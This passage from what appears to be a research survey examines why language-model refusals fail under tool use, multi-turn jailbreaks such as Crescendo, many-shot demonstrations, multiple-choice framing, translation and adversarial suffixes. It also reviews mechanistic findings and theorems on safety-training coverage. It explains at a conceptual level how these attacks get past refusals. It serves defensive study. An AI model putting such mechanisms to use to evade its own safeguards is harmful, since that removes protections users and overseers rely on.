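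*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal representations at two positions in each prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the markers between the instruction and the reply. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model went on to answer had representations close to those of harmful requests it refused. At the last marker, the representations of the answered harmful requests were closer to those of harmless requests that the model answered. The representation at the end of the instruction therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, while the one at the last marker seems to reflect whether the model will refuse.

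To test this, the researchers added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding a harmfulness direction to a harmless prompt changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No", which the researchers take as a sign that refusal is separate from the judgement of harm. This second result is weaker evidence because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction might make that word more likely regardless of how the model judges the prompt.

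This separation may explain some failures with tools. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests from AgentHarm with and without tools. In one condition they made the tools visible but told the model to reply in prose, and in another they told it to use the tools. The table shows refusal rates for five of the models, and the AUROC of a harm direction computed only from the prompts without tools.

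| Model | Refused, no tools | Refused, tools visible | Refused, told to use tools | AUROC, no tools | AUROC, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% | 0.947 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% | 0.937 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% | 0.944 | 0.913 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 0.911 | 0.825 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% | 0.811 | 0.758 |

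When the models had tools, refusals fell far more than the harm signal did. Rodríguez and colleagues compared requests with similar harm scores and found that the models refused less often with tools, particularly when the scores were lowest. They conclude that a request needs a higher harm score for a model to refuse it with tools than without them.

That comparison assumes that a given score means the same thing in both settings, which is uncertain. The harm directions with and without tools had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, whereas directions from two halves of the data in one setting had a similarity of at least 0.94. The study also detected compliance differently in the two settings, using a judge model for prose and the tool calls for actions.

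Multiple-choice questions may weaken the refusal signal itself. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested questions about hazardous science and computer security that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused in open form. In that form, the model's representations of the questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. In multiple-choice form, the similarity fell to about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The instruction to answer with a letter was the decisive factor.

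The researchers then switched off the ten attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letter. The probability of a token that typically opens a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, and the probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 65%. Selecting an answer therefore competes with refusing to some extent, but these heads account for only a small part of the lost refusals. The results were even weaker for Qwen3 8B.

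### Two accounts of gradual conversations

Researchers disagree about which of these failures occurs in long conversations. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied conversations that begin harmlessly and gradually approach a harmful aim. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct and a version of it with a defence called circuit breakers.

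Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, built that defence by fine-tuning the model's representations directly. Training makes the representation of harmful text perpendicular to what it was in the original model, which disrupts a harmful reply as the model writes it. It also keeps the representations of harmless text close to the originals. Across a range of single-turn tests, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%. In the gradual conversations, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it cut the rate only from 64.2% to 54.2%. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the defence clearly transferred poorly to gradual conversations.

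To find out why, they trained nonlinear probes (small neural networks) to distinguish tokens in harmful single-turn replies from tokens in harmless ones. The probes were 99.7% accurate on the original model and 99.9% accurate on the defended one. These figures may be too high, because the researchers appear to have split the data by token, which could put tokens from one reply in both the training and test sets.

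Bullwinkel and colleagues then took the final harmful reply from each of five successful conversations and varied how many earlier turns came before it. The probes classified a smaller share of the reply's tokens as harmful when more turns were included, and the share usually dropped sharply with the first earlier turn. When a direct harmful request replaced the conversation, the share rose again, although the reply was identical. They suggest that the model's representations stay in a harmless region throughout the conversation because each prompt lacks explicit harm.

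Putting the whole conversation into one user message gave nearly identical results. This suggests that the accumulated text matters, rather than its division into turns. If so, more multi-turn training examples would help only if their text also led up to harm gradually.

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) conclude instead that the multi-turn attacks they studied don't succeed by hiding harm from the model, and that signals related to refusal change partly independently of signals related to harmfulness. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on conversations from Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate at later turns, especially along a direction computed from the final turns of other conversations. That harmfulness direction had only a weak cosine similarity with a direction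 related to refusal.

Their refusal-related direction measures refusal only indirectly. It separates successful attacks from failed ones, and an attack can fail either because the model refused or because its reply was useless. They acknowledge a simpler possible explanation for the harm result, which is that later messages state the harmful aim more openly. The harmless test prompts include questions about cooking a turkey and Napoleon's invasion of Russia, so a direction that tracked only sensitive subjects would separate them from the harmful prompts fairly well.

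Bullwinkel and colleagues examined tokens in the model's reply, using probes trained on single turns, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message and got their best results from directions trained on conversations. The studies also used different metrics. A probe that labels only scores above 0.5 as harmful would miss every harmful conversation if they all scored 0.3, but its AUROC would still be a perfect 1 if every harmless conversation scored 0.1. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no harmless conversations for comparison, so both sets of results could be correct.

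Single-turn probes can also mislead in a related case. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) studied whether models represent that a question lacks the information needed to answer it. On conversations, single-turn probes had an AUROC of 0.20 to 0.55 in three of four models, so some ranked the examples backwards. Probes trained on conversations reached 0.925 to 0.935, which indicates that the models' activations did contain the information, but in a different direction. However, a classifier that saw only the words of the user's messages could also make much of this distinction, so the successful probes may have relied on superficial cues.

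Extra turns don't always weaken the signal much. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a method for making refusals more constructive, uses a detector based on similarity to refusal. The detector flagged 93.0% of harmful requests on their own and 89.5% after one harmless exchange on the same topic. A single exchange is a mild test, but the result is consistent with Jordan's finding that one such exchange doesn't make models more compliant.

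### How to decide between them

A better test would use harmful and harmless conversations on the same subjects, and measure both the user's last message and the reply. It would also compare probes trained on single turns with probes trained on conversations. Researchers could then match single requests and conversations by harm score, as Rodríguez and colleagues did for tools. If the model refused equally often at equal scores, a weaker harm signal would explain the failures. If it refused less often in conversations at the same score, a weaker link between the harm signal and refusal would explain them.

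Researchers would get a more convincing answer by raising the harm signal in a late turn to the level it has when the same request comes alone. If refusals returned, the signal had probably been too weak, and if they didn't, a strong harm signal would not be enough to produce a refusal. Each explanation may hold for some conversations. *HARC* (2026) reports that attacks suppress the harmfulness and refusal directions before the reply begins, and proposes fine-tuning that couples the two.

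### Drift under many demonstrations

Demonstrations of harmful compliance also move a request's representation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues kept one harmful question fixed and placed 1 to 16 such demonstrations before it. They plotted the last token's representation on two axes that capture most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts given on their own. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the representation lay among the harmful prompts after one demonstration and among the harmless ones after 16. The points for two, four and eight demonstrations lay in order between those two positions.

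This gradual movement is consistent with the power law in the negative log-likelihood of harmful replies, but the plots don't show that the movement causes compliance. Two axes leave out most of a representation, and the last token's position in the plot could reflect the reply the model is about to generate rather than how it represents the request.

The researchers explain the drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which reading N demonstrations shifts the representation Z of the question x by about

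ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σᵢ ∇Z(x) · ∇Lᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the training loss on demonstration i, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and η is the step size. The formula assumes that reading demonstrations acts like a training step, so it can't be used to prove that it does. Because the formula averages over the demonstrations, 16 that all push in the same direction produce the same shift as one unless η grows with N. The formula therefore doesn't explain the gradual drift without that added condition.

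Based on this explanation, the researchers added one demonstration of refusal after the question as a remedy. On Llama 3.1 8B, this kept the attack success rate at or below 4.2% even with 256 harmful demonstrations. It also lowered the rate for Crescendo conversations from 77.0% to zero, so the remedy isn't limited to attacks that use demonstrations. GPT-4o was less vulnerable to begin with, and its rate with many demonstrations fell from 10.2% to 4.5%.

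Chen, Zhang and colleagues say the remedy works because the added refusal pulls the question's representation back into the safe region. But in a model that reads from left to right, text after the question can't change the question's representation, so the added refusal must act on later tokens, where the reply begins. Plotting the representations of those tokens with and without the added refusal would show whether it reverses the drift or just gives the model a recent refusal to imitate.

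### One refusal direction across languages

The internal evidence for generalization is much stronger for translation, which changes a request's wording but not its structure. Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages besides English. Removing the English refusal direction made models answer far more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions from German, Chinese or Thai also worked, typically raising compliance to around 90% or more. Adding a direction had the opposite effect, although less reliably in Yoruba. Because these are interventions, they show that refusals in different languages depend on a shared direction.

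The models still refused at very different rates. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests before any intervention. It also gives a silhouette score, which measures how well the representations of harmful and harmless requests separate into clusters.

| Language | Complied | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 |
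| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 |

This can happen, for example, if a model refuses when r̂·h is above 3 and a request scores 5 in English but 2 in Yoruba. The model then refuses only the English version, though the direction and threshold are the same for both. Removing the direction sets both scores to zero, so the experiment shows that the languages share a direction but doesn't measure how strongly a request in each language activates it.

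Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. Their scores only partly support this. German has the lowest score in the table but nearly the lowest compliance, while Yoruba has the second-highest score and by far the highest compliance. The researchers note that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster, which can raise the score even when the clusters aren't well separated.

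*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found two kinds of failure across 18 languages. Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 96% of harmful requests in Swahili, although probes still detected harm with an AUROC of at least 0.85. The harm signal apparently didn't push the representation far enough along the refusal direction. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell close to chance in the later layers, so the signal had largely disappeared. All the prompts were machine-translated, and poor translations may account for some of this loss.

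It is uncertain whether different input structures share a refusal direction the way different languages do. The harm directions with and without tools have low similarity, which suggests that changing what surrounds a request can alter the model's processing more than translating the request does. Researchers could test this directly by computing the refusal direction from single requests, then removing it from the model's activations on prompts with lists, documents or earlier turns.

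### Differences between models and training methods

The same kind of refusal may work differently in two models, even of the same size, so a refusal direction measured in one may be a poor guide to the other. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three pretrained models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse, using ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with written reasoning, and a form of preference training. In all three models, fine-tuning with reasoning produced the most distinctive refusal direction. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the strength of that direction rose gradually through the layers, while the other methods produced a peak around the middle or later layers. The preference training used a partly different dataset, but the two kinds of fine-tuning used the same prompts.

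Most of the internal measurements come from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Rodríguez and colleagues included a 70-billion-parameter model, but they switched off extended reasoning where possible. Current commercial models often reason at length before replying, and outside researchers can't usually inspect their representations. A probe on the prompt alone would miss any case in which a model detects harm only later, while reasoning, as gpt-oss-20b seemed to do more often at higher effort.

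The measurements also don't show which part of training caused a failure. Rodríguez and colleagues can't say whether the higher threshold with tools came from pretraining, safety training or practice with tools. Taking the same measurements before and after adding harmful tool requests to the safety data would help. A rise in harm scores would suggest that the model had learned to recognize harmful tool requests, while a lower threshold would suggest that the link between recognizing harm and refusing had become stronger.

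## Mathematical results on how much coverage is enough

Several recent theorems address how much of an input structure's range the safety data need to cover, and the answers depend heavily on what the researchers assume about the model. Unlike experiments, the theorems can also apply to arrangements that nobody has tested, provided those assumptions hold.

### Why a low training loss is not enough

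*TRACE*, whose single-turn training method made models safer in conversations, measures the risk of a conversation as the expected number of unsafe replies over T turns. It proves that a low preference-training loss on single-turn examples puts no useful upper limit on this risk without some assumption about coverage.

The proof compares two hypothetical models that behave identically on every training prompt, so they have the same training loss. On all other prompts, one always replies safely and the other never does. The training data contain a finite number of prompts, so a user can open a conversation with a message longer than any of them. Every later prompt in that conversation contains this message, so none of the conversation's prompts are in the training data. The risk is therefore 0 for the first model and T for the second.

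The same argument applies to training on conversations, because a user can always write something longer than the longest training example. However, the argument relies on a model that realistic training is very unlikely to produce. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns on short prompts affects its behaviour on long ones. The result shows that a guarantee needs some assumption about how models generalize, not that they generalize badly.

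Research on length generalization, or how well a model trained on short inputs handles longer ones, makes assumptions of this kind. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) shows that if two limited-precision transformers (the type of network behind current language models) agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all longer strings too. This doesn't contradict the negative result, because no training set contains every string up to a useful length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens.

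Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, estimate how long training inputs must be for simplified transformers to generalize to longer ones. They prove that a model generalizes this way when its internal behaviour on longer inputs can be "simulated" by its behaviour on shorter training inputs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) points to growing evidence that the number of examples and the size of the model often don't determine whether it generalizes to longer inputs. These results concern tasks with an exact right answer for every input, so they apply to refusal only by analogy.

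*TRACE* also identifies a gap within a single reply. Preference training compares whole replies, so it can make a harmful reply much less likely just by making its first token less likely. If that token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.005, the whole reply becomes a hundred times less likely. But if the model does write the token, it may continue exactly as it did before training. The loss on whole replies can therefore be low even when the risk partway through a reply is high.

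### A bound that includes coverage

The main theorem in *TRACE* adds the missing assumptions and gives an upper limit on risk:

risk ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε−Δ))]·B + L

A context c is everything before the model's next token, including the conversation so far and the part of the reply it has already written. Q(c) is the total probability the model gives to unsafe next tokens in that context. The theorem matches some contexts in a conversation with training contexts in which the user has the same harmful aim.

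| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | The original model's Q, added up over the contexts that the trained model reaches in a conversation, on average |
| ρ | The share of B that comes from covered contexts, which have a match in the training data where training reduced Q enough |
| Δ | The size of that reduction: training divided Q by at least e^Δ at the matching training contexts |
| ε | The slack: how much Q can differ, by a factor of up to e^ε, between a context and its match |
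| L | Leakage: the total amount by which training raised Q at contexts that are not covered |

For a covered context c with the training match c̄, the proof has three steps:

Q_new(c) ≤ e^ε · Q_new(c̄) ≤ e^(ε−Δ) · Q_old(c̄) ≤ e^(2ε−Δ) · Q_old(c)

The middle step is the effect of training. The steps on either side use the slack assumption, once for the trained model and once for the original, so ε counts twice. At other contexts, the trained model keeps the original unsafe probability plus any leakage. The theorem also assumes that every unsafe reply contains at least one unsafe token at a context in B, so adding up the unsafe probabilities at those contexts limits how many replies can be unsafe.

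The table shows the bound for some invented values, with B = 2 and L = 0.

| Coverage ρ | Slack ε | Reduction Δ | Upper limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | unlimited | 0.80 |

With the values in the top row, e^(2ε−Δ) is about 0.25, so the unsafe probability falls by about 75% at covered contexts and 45% overall. Lower coverage removes most of this benefit. When ε is 1, the slack cancels the whole effect of training. Even an unlimited reduction at covered contexts leaves the 40% of B that isn't covered.

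A limit of 1.10 expected unsafe replies per conversation doesn't rule out an unsafe reply in every conversation. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is at most the expected number, so the bound limits the attack success rate only when it is below 1. To guarantee a rate of 5% or less with B = 2, coverage would have to be at least 97.5%, even with an unlimited reduction and no leakage.

The definition of B also limits what the theorem can show. B applies the original model's probabilities to contexts that the trained model reaches, which may differ from those the original model would have reached. For example, a user who is refused may try again in a more dangerous way. If the original model averaged 0.9 unsafe replies in its own conversations, a limit of 1.10 for the trained model would still allow for training having made conversations less safe. B also adds up probabilities over tokens,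 so it can be larger than the number of turns.

Coverage (ρ) and slack (ε) depend on how strictly researchers match contexts. If they require the partly written reply to be identical, ε measures only the effect of the conversation, but few contexts have a match, so ρ is small. Looser matching raises ρ but usually raises ε too. In a many-shot prompt, the final question may have an exact match in the training data, but the demonstrations before it can make a harmful reply far more likely, and ε has to include that increase.

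Another difficulty is that the training method acts on only a few tokens at selected positions. A further theorem in the study accounts for this with κ, the share of the original unsafe probability that these tokens carry. If training divides their probability by e^Δ and doesn't raise the probability of other unsafe tokens, Q falls to at most 1 − κ(1 − e^(−Δ)) of its original value. With κ = 0.5 and Δ = 2, this bound is 57%. A slack of 0.3 then multiplies the bound by 1.82, raising it above 100%.

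The researchers did not estimate ρ, ε or κ for their models. They also ran their tests with greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most likely token, so its sampling probabilities don't directly give the risk in those tests.

### The square-root result

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied adversarial suffixes, which are strings of tokens that a computer search finds and adds to the end of a harmful request to make compliance more likely. They conclude that to defend against suffixes of length M, it is enough to train on suffixes of length proportional to √M.

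The theorem is about a much simpler problem than refusal. A one-layer linear transformer, which leaves out most of the nonlinear steps of a real one, receives N examples of the form (x, y). In each example, y = w·x for the same hidden w, and the model has to predict y for a new x. An attacker adds M more examples and shifts each x by up to a fixed distance, so as to make the prediction as bad as possible. Training uses M_train shifted examples and testing uses M_test. If d is the number of entries in x, the error satisfies

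error ≤ O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where O(·) means "at most proportional to". The last term depends on the fourth power of √M_test / M_train. If the attack becomes four times as long, doubling the training length therefore keeps the bound the same.

However, a bound that stays the same can still be large. With N = 100 and M_test = 100, the expression in the last term is 10,000 when M_train is 10, but 1 when M_train is 100. To stop this term from growing with N, M_train has to grow in proportion to √(N · M_test). The analysis also assumes that M_test is at most proportional to N, so this training length is at least proportional to M_test. The true error may be far below the bound, so a short training length could still work well, but the theorem alone doesn't prove it.

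Fu and colleagues also ran experiments on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to refuse harmful requests with suffixes of a fixed length, from 5 to 50 tokens, and tested it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training with 20-token suffixes lowered the attack success rate by at least 30% at every tested length. It took about 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

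When the tests used the same search method as the training, the attack success rate correlated with √M_test / M_train at more than 0.7 in all five models. With other search methods, the correlation was often weak. On Llama 3 8B, it was 0.26 for one method and zero for another. In some of these cases, training had already reduced nearly all the rates to about zero, which left little variation to explain. The strong correlations also don't show that the square root fits better than a simple ratio of the two lengths. That ratio would probably correlate with the results too, since longer training suffixes made models safer and longer test suffixes made them less safe.

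Two tests without suffixes give some evidence of transfer to other kinds of prompt. One used another language model to reword the requests, and the other placed them in a fictional setting. On Vicuna 7B, the attack success rate for reworded requests fell from 84% to 42% after training with 20-token suffixes but was 55% after training with 50-token suffixes, so longer suffixes didn't reliably improve transfer to rewording. The rate for fictional settings fell from 76% to zero at 20 tokens and stayed there.

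The many-shot experiments seem to conflict with the square-root result. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 demonstrations and tested on up to 30, which gives a ratio of √30 / 10, or about 0.55. Training on 20 suffix tokens and testing on 120 gives the same ratio, √120 / 20. Yet the suffix training worked fairly well, while the many-shot training did not flatten the slope.

The two results are compatible because Fu and colleagues measured attack success rates, not slopes. The many-shot training raised the intercept, so it may also have lowered the attack success rate at 30 demonstrations. The units also differ, since a demonstration contains a whole question and answer. In the regression problem, the shifted examples disrupt the prediction, whereas demonstrations of harmful compliance consistently show a different way of behaving. There is no good reason to expect the square-root rule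 to hold for demonstrations, and nobody has tested it on lists, documents or turns.

### Demonstrations as evidence

A Bayesian account of in-context learning explains why consistent demonstrations could be harder to resist. It holds that a model behaves as if it assigns a probability to each way it might be expected to act, such as complying with harmful requests or refusing them. The prior is the probability before any demonstrations. Each demonstration is evidence that raises the probability of some behaviours and lowers that of others.

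Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula. With only two behaviours, compliance and refusal, the probability of the demonstrated kind of reply after n demonstrations is

p(n) = [q·a^(kn+1) + (1 − q)·b^(kn+1)] / [q·a^(kn) + (1 − q)·b^(kn)]

Here q is the prior for compliance. The demonstrated reply has probability a if the model is complying and b if it is refusing, and k measures how much the model learns from each demonstration. If a is larger than b, then p(n) approaches a as n grows, however small q is. Training that only lowers q therefore delays harmful replies without preventing them. To prevent them, training would have to change a, b or k, or reduce q to exactly zero.

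In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and Wies (2023) proved that, within their framework, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length. The proof does not establish that such prompts fit within a real model's length limit or that ordinary users would write them.

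Arora and colleagues tested what further training changes in small models pretrained on data they had generated. The data came from five random processes in equal amounts, so the researchers knew the correct priors. They fine-tuned the models on only one process and measured how well examples in the prompt could bring back the other four. Moderate amounts of supervised fine-tuning strongly changed the priors but not what the models had learned about each process. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the priors shifted. Preference training changed more of what the models had learned, including about the process it was supposed to favour.

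The formula also predicted fairly well how these small models would respond to more examples. When the researchers fitted it to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the average error was 4.9% of the mean value, compared with 6.2% for a power law. On seven released models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, however, the formulas fitted about equally well. Arora and colleagues therefore don't conclude that language models are Bayesian learners.

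They also compared the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse. The fitted prior for harmful behaviour was lower after this training, but with enough demonstrations the model still became nearly certain of that behaviour. This fits Anil and colleagues' finding that training raised the intercept without flattening the slope. It is less consistent with the flatter slopes Ackerman and Panickssery found after fine-tuning the same instruction-trained model. In Bayesian terms, their fine-tuning may have lowered k by teaching the model to treat demonstrations as weaker evidence of how it should reply. The fitted prior for one model doesn't show that all refusal training works only by lowering q.

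Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use a version in which later demonstrations count for less:

log odds of the demonstrated behaviour = b₀ + γN^s

Here N is the number of demonstrations, b₀ is the log odds of the behaviour with no demonstrations, γ is the strength of the evidence, and s is below 1. The model becomes more likely than not to show the behaviour when N passes N* = (−b₀ / γ)^(1/s). The table compares the two versions using invented values, with a = 0.5, b = 0.05 and k = 0.1 for the version with constant evidence, and γ = 1 and s = 0.5 for the other.

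| Prior probability of compliance | Demonstrations needed, constant evidence | Demonstrations needed, declining evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 30 | 48 |
| 1 in a million | 60 | 191 |
| 1 in a billion | 90 | 429 |

If every demonstration provides the same amount of evidence, training that makes compliance a thousand times less likely at the start adds only 30 to the number of demonstrations needed. If each demonstration provides less evidence than the last, the same training protects the model much more, and it could be enough for a model with a short length limit. So even if the Bayesian account is right, whether lowering the prior is enough depends on how quickly the evidence declines.

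Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using up to 128 demonstrations of yes-or-no answers that expressed traits such as narcissism. They also steered the model by adding a direction to its internal representations, which shifted the log odds by a roughly constant amount within a moderate range. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. However, they held out particular steering strengths rather than the longest prompts, so they did not test whether the formula can predict behaviour on longer prompts than those used to fit it. Answering yes or no about a trait is also much simpler than refusing a harmful request.

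### Why safe behaviour may be harder to generalize

Safety training might transfer poorly because safe behaviour is harder to learn. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that the relationship between a task and the right way to do it is more complicated when the task must be done safely. An agent could therefore imitate a safe teacher perfectly on its training tasks but still do badly on new ones.

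Their theorem uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest amount by which a function's output can change for each unit of change in its input. Functions with higher constants are generally harder to learn from examples. The researchers studied a controller for a simple physical system with the state

xₜ₊₁ = F·xₜ + G·uₜ + disturbance

where uₜ is the controller's action, and F and G are fixed matrices. The task sets how much each kind of deviation in x costs. An ordinary controller performs best on average under random disturbances, while a safe one performs best under the worst disturbance of limited total size. For the functions that turn a task into the best controller, the theorem gives

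safe constant / ordinary constant ≥ c³ / [‖F‖ · (2 + 4‖G‖²/r)]

Here ‖F‖ and ‖G‖ are the sizes of the matrices F and G, and r is the smallest penalty for taking action. The value c, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the system's extremes line up in one direction.

With c, ‖G‖ and r all equal to 1, the safe constant is at least 17 times the ordinary one when ‖F‖ is 0.01. When ‖F‖ is 0.2, the lower limit on this ratio is only 0.83, so the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder. For these values of c, ‖G‖ and r, the theorem also requires ‖F‖ to be below about 0.26, and the fixed matrices must have a special symmetric form. The ratio is largest when ‖F‖ is close to zero. The system then settles by itself and the ordinary controller hardly needs to change between tasks, so part of the large gap comes from the ordinary problem becoming very easy. In simulations, though, the safe constant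 was consistently higher, even when the theorem's conditions didn't hold.

The researchers then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or an ordinary one in three settings. The table shows how far the agents' outputs were from their teacher's. The units differ between settings, so only rows for the same setting are comparable.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
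|---|---|---|---|
| Simple physical system | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| Simple physical system | Ordinary | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Simulated drone | Safe (avoids danger zones) | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Simulated drone | Safe (withstands disturbances) | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Simulated drone | Ordinary | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Customer-records software | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Customer-records software | Ordinary | 15.77 | 16.93 |

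In the customer-records setting, the agent was Llama 3.2 1B and the teacher was GPT-5.2, prompted either with safety requirements (the safe teacher) or without them (the ordinary teacher). The safe teacher would, for example, warn the user about an invalid email address before continuing. The agent imitated both teachers about equally well on training tasks, but on new tasks its error rose by about 57% with the safe teacher and 7% with the ordinary one. This is the most relevant result for language models, although it comes from a single small model. The error measures distance from the teacher's output, so a larger error may mean different wording or a failed task rather than harm.

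These experiments vary the task rather than the arrangement of a fixed request. They also define safety as doing a legitimate task carefully, whereas refusal often means giving much the same short reply to very different requests. That could be easier to learn than giving helpful answers. Refusal is difficult to learn at the boundary, where a small change in the request should switch the model from helping to refusing. The theory is therefore more relevant to agents that have to complete a task safely, and to requests close to the boundary, than to plainly harmful requests placed in a list or a long document.

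### Quantities that developers could measure

Developers have access to their models' probabilities and training data, so they could estimate many of the terms in these results. In the bound from *TRACE*, Δ is the easiest to estimate, because it requires only the training contexts and copies of the model from before and after training. To estimate ε, a developer could put the same request alone and late in a conversation, add the same partly written reply to both, and compare the probability of unsafe next tokens. If that probability in the trained model is 2% when the request is alone and 10% in the conversation, ε is at least log 5, or about 1.6. For training to help under the theorem, Δ would have to be more than twice ε, so training would have to reduce the unsafe probability at the training example by a factor of more than 25.

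The theorem requires the slack to hold for every covered context, so a sample average would be too optimistic, and even the sample maximum may be too low. Estimating ρ, B and L is even harder, because someone must judge which next tokens are unsafe at each point in many conversations, including those where users adapt to the model's replies. A developer who has such conversations can measure the attack success rate directly, so the separate terms would mainly help explain a high rate. Low coverage would suggest adding new kinds of example, while high slack would suggest that refusals learned on existing examples don't carry over to the new structure.

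The Bayesian quantities are easier to use. A developer could fit b₀, γ and s on prompts with up to 32 demonstrations, predict N*, and check the prediction at several hundred. Repeating this after safety training would show whether training had changed only the starting odds or also the strength of the evidence, and whether N* exceeds the longest prompt the model accepts.

Developers could test the square-root rule on any structure that has a length. For lists, they could train copies of a model on lists of 5, 10 and 20 items, including harmless lists, and find the longest list on which each copy refuses reliably. If that maximum length quadruples when the training length doubles, the rule holds for lists over the range tested. If it only doubles, the lists in the safety data have to grow in proportion to the lists that users might send.
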